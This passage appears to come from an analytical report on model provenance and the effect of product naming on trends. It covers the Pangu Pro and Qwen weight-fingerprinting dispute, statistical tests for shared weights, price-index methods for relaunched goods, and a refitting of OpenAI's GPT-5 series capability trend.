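Huawei and a group called HonestAGI disagree about whether Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was built from another model. Huawei released the model's weights on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

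*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) examines attention, the part of a model that relates the tokens in a text to each other. Each attention layer has four main weight matrices: query, key, value and output. For each type of matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which gave them a series of numbers with one per layer. They then rescaled each series to the same average and spread, and calculated how strongly the two models' series were correlated.

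Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also found similar patterns in the two models' feed-forward layers. As a check, they showed that the method detected a known case of upcycling, in which Alibaba had turned a small Qwen model into a larger one.

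The group also had evidence from Huawei's published code, which, according to Zhang (2025), contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. It said that Pangu Pro was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025) and that Huawei had trained it from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The lab also said it had referred to other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That would explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation. The Decoder noted that HonestAGI's analysis had since disappeared from GitHub.

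The correlation of 0.927 is some evidence of a common origin, but it is weaker than it might seem. The method compares only one number per layer for each type of matrix, and a model of this kind may have only a few dozen layers. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so two smooth curves can match closely without a common origin. To judge the correlation, we need to know how often unrelated models also get high scores.

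### A permutation test for shared weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared weights by measuring the distance between the same matrix in two models and comparing it with the distance expected by chance. The raw distance is hard to interpret on its own because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones.

The test relies on hidden units, the thousands of small components in each layer that each calculate one number. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their attached weights doesn't change the model's answers. Unit 500 in one model therefore has no special resemblance to unit 500 in another model trained from separate random starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but not their order.

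The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. It can be true even if both developers used the same data, or if one trained its model on the other model's answers.

In the simplest version of the test, the analyst measures how similar the two models' weights are, then repeatedly shuffles the hidden units of one model and measures again each time. If the models are independent, the original order of the units is another random order, so the original similarity should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. If it is higher than all the similarities from 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give. Getting a lower p-value requires more shuffles, which take more computing time.

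A faster version avoids the repeated shuffling. For each layer, a computer compares every hidden unit in one model with every unit in the other, then pairs them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units:

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units, and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. r is 1 if every unit's partner is in the same position and close to 0 if the pairing is random. With 10,000 units, even an r of 0.05 has a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

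Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, which make 69 related pairs and 141 independent ones. The faster test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format. For independent pairs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold would wrongly flag about seven of the 141. A threshold of one in a billion would avoid nearly all such errors and would still have caught every related pair.

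The signal also survived a lot of further training. Llemma, one of the related models, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's training. Among larger models, the test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

This version fails if someone shuffles the hidden units after copying a model. A more robust version uses the gate and up projections, two matrices that feed the same hidden units. Anyone who shuffles the units has to shuffle both matrices the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test pairs the two models' units twice, once with each matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works on models of different sizes, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its result isn't guaranteed to be a true p-value,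 although it behaved like one on the 141 independent model pairs.

Neither version shows which model came first. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from the same base give the same kind of result as a base and its derivative.

### Error rates on a shared benchmark

Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting related models. Their own method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. It finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. If the models are related, this rotation should be close to no rotation or to a simple shuffle.

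| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Related models found at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal activity on sample texts | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Spread of attention weights by layer | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Token embeddings | 100% | 100% |

HonestAGI's method does very well here, but *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested it on a harder task. Using a collection of more than 110 model pairs, the paper compared pairs of independently developed models with pairs from the same series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially, even around a cut-off of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. That scale may not correspond exactly to the correlation of 0.927 in the Pangu case, but the overlap shows that models can score high without copied weights.

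In a further comparison of 25 models, Zhang and Goldstein classified Pangu Pro as a model "of unclear origin". An analyst should classify it the same way, and record that Qwen2.5-14B is its alleged base and that Huawei denies this.

### Comparing only the outputs

All these methods need the weights or internal activity of both models, which outsiders can't get if a company offers its model only as a service. The API identity tests described earlier don't help, because they check whether a model is unchanged, and a derivative has changed by definition. The analyst instead needs some feature of the outputs that survives further training.

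*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes LLMPrint, a method in which researchers construct hundreds of prompts that each push the base model to prefer one particular token over another. They then give the same prompts to the suspect model and check whether it has the same preferences. If an unrelated model's preferences were like coin flips, it would match the base model on about 150 of 300 prompts, and the chance of 200 or more matches would be less than one in a hundred million. Real models agree more often than that because they learn from similar text, so the researchers have to check the threshold for calling two models related against models known to be unrelated.

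In tests on five base models and about 700 suspect models, LLMPrint detected most derivatives and had a false positive rate close to zero. Constructing its prompts takes a lot of computation, and the method may stop working if developers make future models less vulnerable to manipulation by such prompts.

Simpler comparisons of outputs are much less reliable. When Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the next token, Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested several methods on 55 pairs of models in *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025). One that uses only outputs, QueRE, gave a perfect similarity score of 1.0 to Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, which are unrelated. Another gave 0.997 to Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are also unrelated.

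### Why unrelated models can look alike

Some false positives come from the similarity measure. REEF compares two models' internal activity on 200 sample texts, using a score called CKA that runs from 0 to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that CKA can reach 0.976 for unrelated models when each produces 8,192 numbers per text for 200 texts.

Two unrelated models can get a high CKA score because long lists of random numbers all differ from one another by about the same amount. The 200 texts are therefore about equally far apart in both models, which raises their CKA score. For purely random activity, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the length of each list and n is the number of texts. With d = 8,192 and n = 200, the score is 0.976. A corrected version of CKA removes this bias.

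Real models' activity isn't purely random, but the gap between REEF's scores for related and unrelated models can still be small. In tests by Wang and colleagues, REEF scored Mistral 7B at 0.830 against an unrelated model, Yi-1.5-6B, and at 0.850 against a model built from Mistral 7B.

Comparing normalisation layers can mislead in a similar way. These layers keep the numbers inside a model at a manageable size, and each contains a list of weights that usually start at 1. If two unrelated lists each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 after training, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. Almost all of that similarity comes from the shared starting value. Subtracting each list's average first reduces the expected similarity to about zero.

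A shared architecture or shared training data does not prove copying. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, data and procedure but different random starting weights, and tested them at four points during training. Their four weight-based tests produced 16 p-values, of which only one was below 0.05 (0.027), about what chance would produce. Zhang and Goldstein also found no significant match between the embeddings of models with different starting weights, even when the models were trained on the same data. They found some similar patterns in the attention layers, however, which is a reason for caution about HonestAGI's attention-based method.

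Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are poor evidence of whether one model was copied from another. Two developers can use the same tokenizer for separately trained models, and a developer can replace the tokenizer of a model it has copied. The difference between the tokenizers of Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5-14B therefore doesn't rule out copying by Huawei. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer and retrained its embeddings from scratch. Their test found no significant match with the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but an overwhelming one after 3.3 billion.

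### Upstage opens its training records

Critics made a similar allegation against the South Korean company Upstage, claiming that its model Solar Open 100B was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The claim was especially damaging because the South Korean government had selected Solar Open for a project to build an independent national model. Upstage responded with evidence from the model's training.

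On 2 January 2026, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a briefing for about 70 industry and government officials, with about 2,000 people watching online. Digital Today reports that Kim showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage also disclosed experimental data. Kim called the claim false, asked for an apology, and said that developers are allowed to refer to another model's architecture.

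Checkpoints can be stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models. If Upstage started from GLM's weights, the earliest checkpoints should resemble GLM most closely and already perform well. If it started from random weights, those checkpoints should perform badly and show no match in a test like the permutation test. Logs also record how quickly the model improved, though a log without checkpoints would be easier to fake.

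Upstage's evidence supports recording Solar Open as a model trained from scratch. Huawei's denial, by contrast, gave outsiders no comparable training record to examine.

### What to record about a derivative

For each derivative, a forecaster should record the base model, how much computation the second developer added, and how much the model improved on its base. For the base, the forecaster should also record the exact version and whether both companies confirm it, only one does, or outsiders inferred it from a test.

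Recording the added computation separately prevents double counting. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, and Cursor's own training made up 85% of its total computation, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). If Moonshot's training of the base counts as 1 unit, Composer 2 totals about 4 units and Composer 2.5 about 6.7. Adding the three models' totals gives 11.7 units, but this counts Moonshot's training three times. The companies used about 9.7 units.

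The gain over the base model should come from tests that the same people ran with the same software, with the developers' own scores listed alongside. For Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the record would then list a gain of 8.6 points in Cursor's tests and 0.7 points against Moonshot's published score. It is also useful to compare successive models built on the same base. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share a starting point, so a fair comparison between them would measure improvements in Cursor's own training rather than a better base.

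## How to detect relabelling and correct a trend

In the seven cases, names distorted trends in different directions, so the remedies differ too.

| Case | Name | Product | Error in the trend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's G92 cards | 9800 GTX+ became GTS 250 | Same speed, lower price | Speed grows too slowly, and a gradual price cut looks sudden | One point for speed, several dated prices |
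| Tesla K40 | Six names | Almost identical cards | Rate barely changes, but the margin of error is too narrow | Group cards by chip design |
| Nvidia racks and chip processes | The number changed meaning | Racks became much faster, some processes barely changed | Speed per GPU grows too slowly, density too fast | Plot a physical quantity per fixed unit |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other same-name updates | Stayed the same | Sometimes improved as much as a new product | Progress disappears or moves to the wrong date | One row per snapshot |
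| Llama 4 Maverick | Covered two versions | Meta released a different version from the one it advertised | Score too high | Score the released version |
| Compute tiers and point releases | Gained a suffix or a decimal | More computation per answer, or a new model | Growth too fast if only the later points are Pro tiers | Keep to one tier and ignore the size of the decimal |
| Composer 2 | New developer's name | Further training on Kimi K2.5 | Newcomers seem to catch up too quickly | Record the base model and the gain over it |

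Merging similar entries corrects the K40 list but would hide the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so analysts need a way to decide what counts as one product. Price statisticians make this decision every month, because shops often withdraw goods and bring them back in new packaging.

### How price statisticians treat relaunched goods

A matched-model index compares only identical items that shops sold in both periods. With n such items, a common version takes the geometric mean of their price ratios:

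P = [(p₁,ₜ / p₁,₀) × … × (pₙ,ₜ / pₙ,₀)]^(1/n)

Here p₁,₀ is the price of item 1 in the base period and p₁,ₜ is its price in period t. Because each item is compared only with itself, a change in quality can't be mistaken for a change in price.

Matching products by name or barcode fails when a seller relaunches an item under a new one. For example, Nvidia relaunched the 9800 GTX+ as the GTS 250. An index that matches names would record the card's fall from $229 to $149, or 35%, but miss any later change under the new name. Linking the two names extends the fall to $129, or 44%.

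Relaunches can also hide price increases. Chessa's *MARS* compares two price indexes for televisions at a Dutch electronics chain. The index that treated each barcode as a separate product fell, because existing models usually became cheaper and the higher prices of their replacements were not counted. The other index used the average price of all televisions sold, so every shift towards more expensive sets counted as a price increase, even when customers were paying for better quality.

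Hedonic regression avoids matching altogether by estimating what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. For chips, a simple version is

ln pᵢ,ₜ = a + b ln Fᵢ + c ln Mᵢ + d ln Bᵢ + δₜ + εᵢ,ₜ

where p is the price of chip i in period t, F is its peak speed in one number format, M is its memory and B is its memory bandwidth. The coefficients b, c and d measure how strongly the price depends on each characteristic, and ε is the part of the price that the equation leaves unexplained. The term δₜ is the change in log price since the first period for a chip with the same characteristics. If δₜ is −0.5, such a chip now costs 39% less, since e^(−0.5) is about 0.61.

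The equation doesn't include the product's name, so a rename alone can't create an apparent improvement. It can also adjust for minor variants. If c, the exponent on memory, were 0.3, for example, doubling the memory should raise the price by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. An 80 GB chip that cost 23% more than the 40 GB version would be equally good value.

The analyst still has to include every characteristic that matters. The equation above has no term for the speed of the links between chips, so it would treat Nvidia's A800 as equal to the A100. Duplicates also still distort the margin of error, since six K40s would enter the regression as six observations.

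### Choosing how finely to define a product

Chessa, who works at Statistics Netherlands, developed MARS to decide which barcodes to group together. The name stands for "match adjusted R squared". If every barcode is its own product, each product is perfectly uniform, but many disappear when sellers relaunch them. If all televisions are one product, that product never disappears, but it mixes cheap sets with expensive ones. MARS gives each possible grouping a score that balances the two problems:

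MARS = R² × μ

The first factor measures how similar the items within each product are, judged by price:

R² = Σₖ qₖ (p̄ₖ − p̄)² / Σᵢ qᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

In the denominator, pᵢ is the price of item i, qᵢ is the number sold and p̄ is the average price of everything sold that month. In the numerator, p̄ₖ is the average price of product k, which may combine several items, and qₖ is the number sold. R² is 1 if all the items within each product have the same price, and 0 if the grouping explains none of the price differences.

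The second factor, μ, measures continuity as the share of this month's unit sales that comes from products the shop also sold in the base month.

In Chessa's example, a shop sells three items. Item A is about to leave the shop and sold 1 unit this month at €2. Item B is new and sold 20 units at €4. Item C, which the shop sells throughout, sold 40 units at €2. B may be a relaunch of A.

| Grouping | R² | μ | MARS |
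|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 1 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| A with B, C separate | 0.929 | 1 | 0.929 |
| B with C, A separate | 0.008 | 1 | 0.008 |
| A with C, B separate | 1 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| All together | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If all three products are kept separate, μ is 41/61, or 0.672, because only A and C existed in the base month. Linking B to A raises μ to 1, because the combined product existed in both months. The link lowers R² only slightly, because only one of the combined product's 21 units sold at the old price. MARS therefore picks the grouping that treats B as a relaunch of A.

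The best level of detail for defining a product depends on how often sellers replace their goods. Chessa (2021), in *A Product Match Adjusted R Squared Method for Defining Products*, found that single barcodes work well for food and drink but not for clothing, pharmacy products or electronics. For televisions in the earlier study, MARS defined a product by screen size and screen type in one year, and by screen size, screen type and brand in the next two years, when each product covered about seven barcodes on average.

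Analysts can also use MARS to find labelling errors. Merging consistently labelled items cannot lower continuity, yet in two years of the dairy data a broader grouping had lower continuity than the separate barcodes. Chessa found that the retailer had renamed some of its categories, which made existing products look new. The same check can be applied to a list of chips. If grouping the rows by family lowers continuity between years, someone has probably renamed a family.

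### Where the analogy with AI models fails

A price index holds quality constant to measure price, but a capability trend measures quality itself. A matched-model index of AI ability would compare each snapshot only with itself, and because a fixed snapshot doesn't improve, the index would show only noise. The method does suit a chart of what a given model or chip costs over time.

MARS also judges similarity by price, the quantity that the index tracks. In Chessa's example, grouping A with C gives a perfect R² of 1, although the two may have nothing in common except a price of €2. Doing the same with AI models would mean grouping them by score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would become one product because their ECI values differ by only 0.4 points. Any release that failed to improve would merge with its predecessor, so the method would remove the evidence that could show a slowdown.

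Finally, MARS can combine barcodes but can't split one. Combining is enough in shops because each item has its own barcode. But an AI developer can release a new model under an old name, as with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the analyst then has to split one entry into two.

### A procedure for release series

Analysts can still borrow the statisticians' main precaution, which is to define the product explicitly before calculating a trend.

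1. **Fix the unit before looking at the scores.** Decide what the chart measures, what counts as one product, which compute tier to use and which date counts as the release. For a chart of chip speed, the unit might be a chip design. For AI models, it might be a snapshot of the developer's main model at the standard tier.
2. **Establish identity from evidence other than the scores.** Useful evidence includes dated identifiers, specifications and release notes. A direct statement from the seller is especially helpful, such as Nvidia's notice about the GTS 250. If published specifications conflict, recalculate the peak speed from the number of processors and the clock.
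3. **Compare each step with the noise floor.** For the ECI, the two entries for one Gemini 2.5 Flash model differ by 1.8 points. A smaller step doesn't show that two models are the same, only that the scores can't tell them apart.
4. **Merge, keep or replace each entry.** Merge two entries if the evidence shows that they are the same product, and use the earlier date. Keep both if the products differ, even if their scores don't. Replace a score or date that belongs to another version, as with the experimental Maverick's Arena rating.
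5. **Refit the trend under several rules and report the spread.** Include at least one rule that keeps every entry, and test the effect of removing each entry in turn.

The evidence about identity and the evidence from scores can disagree, so it helps to decide in advance what to do in each situation.

| Evidence about identity | Scores within the noise floor | Scores further apart |
|---|---|---|
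| Same product | Merge | Check for testing differences or an unannounced update, then merge if there was no update |
| Different products | Keep both | Keep both |
| Unclear | Fit the trend both ways | Look for more evidence, then fit it both ways |

Refitting is worthwhile even when it changes little. Chessa tried a hybrid grouping that kept stable barcodes separate and combined only new and declining ones. The price indexes hardly changed, so the choice of grouping was less of a concern. Epoch AI used a demanding version of this test to compare growth curves. It kept another curve under consideration if that curve predicted better than the best overall curve in at least 5% of the refits.

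### The procedure applied to OpenAI's GPT-5 series

OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 are a good test because the series is short and contains one flat result. The scores below are from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026. The margins come from the published 90% intervals and assume the errors in two scores are independent.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Change | Margin of error for the change |
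|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | +3.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | +3.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | +2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | +2.4 | 3.6 |

The unit here is the main general-purpose model at the standard tier. That excludes the Pro tiers and GPT-5.3 Codex, the only version of GPT-5.3 in the table. The choice is harder for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI released three models with that number on the same day: Sol (ECI 161.1), Terra (158.9) and Luna (156.2). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the next generation, uses Sol as its point of comparison. That is a reason, independent of Sol's ECI score, to treat it as the main model.

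OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 as a new model, so under this rule it is a separate product and stays in the series. A line through all six models rises by 13.5 points a year. Without GPT-5.1, the line rises by 12.3 points a year.

Removing GPT-5.1 lowers the growth rate, even though the model made no progress, because a low point early in a series makes the line steeper, by the slope formula from the G92 example. GPT-5.1 came out 88 days before the average release date of the other five models, and it lies 3.3 points below the line through them.

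Other reasonable rules give other rates.

| Rule | ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| Keep all six models | 13.5 |
| Add GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.6 |
| Keep only models that beat every earlier one in the series | 12.3 |
| Merge GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, with GPT-5's date and the average score | 12.5 |
| Use the best score so far on each day | 12.5 |
| Interpolate daily between records | 12.6 |
| Use GPT-5.6 Terra instead of Sol | 11.7 |
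| Start the series with GPT-5.1 | 16.5 |

Including GPT-5.1 raises the rate from 12.3 to 13.5 points a year. Starting the series with GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5 has a larger effect. The first score is about the same but comes 98 days later, so later scores seem to rise much faster. The choice between Sol and Terra also matters more than whether GPT-5.1 is included. Reporting only the rates with and without GPT-5.1 would therefore understate the uncertainty.

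The series also covers only one developer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration that year was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic sped up only in late 2025. If so, OpenAI's rate represented the whole frontier well at first but has since become less representative.

### Why a flat result should stay in

Without GPT-5.1, the trend is 12.3 points a year, so we would expect a gain of about 3.3 points in the 98 days after GPT-5. GPT-5.1's score was flat, and the upper end of its interval allows a gain of only 0.8 points. This is evidence that OpenAI's releases don't improve at a steady rate, at least on this index.

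Deleting GPT-5.1 would hide this unevenness. With all six models, the usual formula gives the slope a standard error of 2.0 points a year. Without GPT-5.1, it falls to 0.6, because the other five lie close to a straight line. The forecast would look three times as precise only because the analyst had removed the worst-fitting point.

A flat result at the end of the series would have the opposite effect on the slope. If OpenAI had released another model on 1 October 2026 with the same score as Sol, including it would lower the rate from 13.5 to 11.7 points a year. That result might be the first sign of a slowdown, which an analyst who routinely deletes flat results would miss.

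Analysts have good reason to leave out a flat release in two cases: when there is evidence that it is the same product as its predecessor, and when they are asking about the best model available. In the second case, the "state of the art on release" filter excludes GPT-5.1 whatever the analyst thinks of it, but the analyst should choose that filter before seeing the scores. Tracking the best score so far on each day is a useful addition, because it also leaves out GPT-5.1's score but still counts the four months without an improvement.

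The scores in a series should also come from the same edition of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162. Sol's score in September was 161.1. Astra's lead is therefore about 4 points, but combining its new score with Sol's September score would make it 4.9.

Epoch AI has since changed the method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. These comparisons would be better than the margins in the table above, which assume independent errors. However, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) says the new version depends on how perfect scores are treated, which matters more as models reach the top of more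 benchmarks. An analyst who adds new models should download the whole series again and refit it.

### Forecasting questions that depend on a name

Forecasting sites often post questions about when a company will release a product with a particular name. These questions are easy to understand, but forecasters have to predict the company's branding as well as its technical progress.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023. A model with a different name could count if it was the successor to GPT-4, but an update such as GPT-4.5 could not. The model also had to be available to anyone, either free or through a paid subscription. The final crowd forecast was 2%, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year.

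The answer for 2023 was clear, but the wording could have been hard to apply in a later year. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and both scored far above GPT-4 on the ECI. Neither had a GPT number, and the criteria include no rule for telling a successor from an update, so someone would have had to decide whether o1 was the successor to GPT-4.

Other question writers relied on OpenAI's own description of its models. A market reproduced in Mantic's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* would count a model with another name only if OpenAI made clear it was the model everyone had expected to be GPT-5. Another market on Mantic, about OpenAI's version numbers, counts a model as a flagship if OpenAI says it is one, even if it involves trade-offs or cost-cutting. These rules reduce disputes, but they let the company selling the model decide whether it counts.

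A new name can also appear after most of the progress has happened. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, opened the day after GPT-4's release, drew about 1,200 forecasters, and resolved on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points above the original GPT-4 on the ECI, but by June o3-pro had already scored 21.3 points above it. About 90% of the measured gain therefore came before GPT-5's release.

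### The GPT-5 question rewritten around a threshold

A version of the RAND question based on measured ability could read:

> Will OpenAI release a model to the general public by 31 December 2023 that scores at least 13 points higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index?

The threshold of 13 points is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 113.0, so it requires another step of about the same size. Using the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 118.2, would cut the threshold to 8 points.

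Nobody could have asked the question in this form in 2023, since the index's scale depends on GPT-5. A question writer at the time could have used a fixed set of benchmarks instead. But we can use the later scores to see how the rewritten question would have resolved. No OpenAI model released in 2023 scored higher than the original GPT-4, so the answer is still no. The results differ if the question asks when OpenAI would first reach the threshold.

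| Points above GPT-4 | First OpenAI model to reach the threshold | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | o1-mini and o1-preview | 12 September 2024 |
| 13 | o1 | 17 December 2024 |
| 20 | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 |
| 23 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |

With a threshold of 13 points, the question would have resolved almost eight months before OpenAI used the name GPT-5. Forecasters who expected rapid progress but did not know what OpenAI would call its models would have got credit for being right.

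The result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the gap between o1 and GPT-4 is 16.5 points, 3.5 above the threshold, with a margin of error of about 4.2. The question should specify that it resolves on the central scores, so that a wide interval doesn't lead to a dispute.

It also needs rules for the index itself:

- Both scores must come from the same edition, published six months after the deadline. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score, and collecting them can take time.
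- If Epoch AI changes the two models that fix the scale, the threshold becomes 65% of the new gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That gap is now 20 points, and 13 is 65% of it.
- The model's public release date counts, not the date of its tests. A Pro tier counts if the public can buy it.
- If Epoch AI never scores the model, the question uses a named set of benchmarks instead.

With a score threshold, developers can train for the benchmarks behind the index, and a change in the index's method can move a model across the threshold long after its release. A question about a name avoids these problems and can resolve within hours, as the Metaculus question did. It is the right question for people who care about the name itself, such as a competitor planning its marketing, but forecasters of AI capability should ask about a score.

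The same difficulty has already arisen with GPT-6. A Metaculus question about its release had only 17 forecasters and a median of May 2027, but OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 4 points, close to the 3.7 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI could plausibly have numbered it as another GPT-5 release, and the question would still be open.
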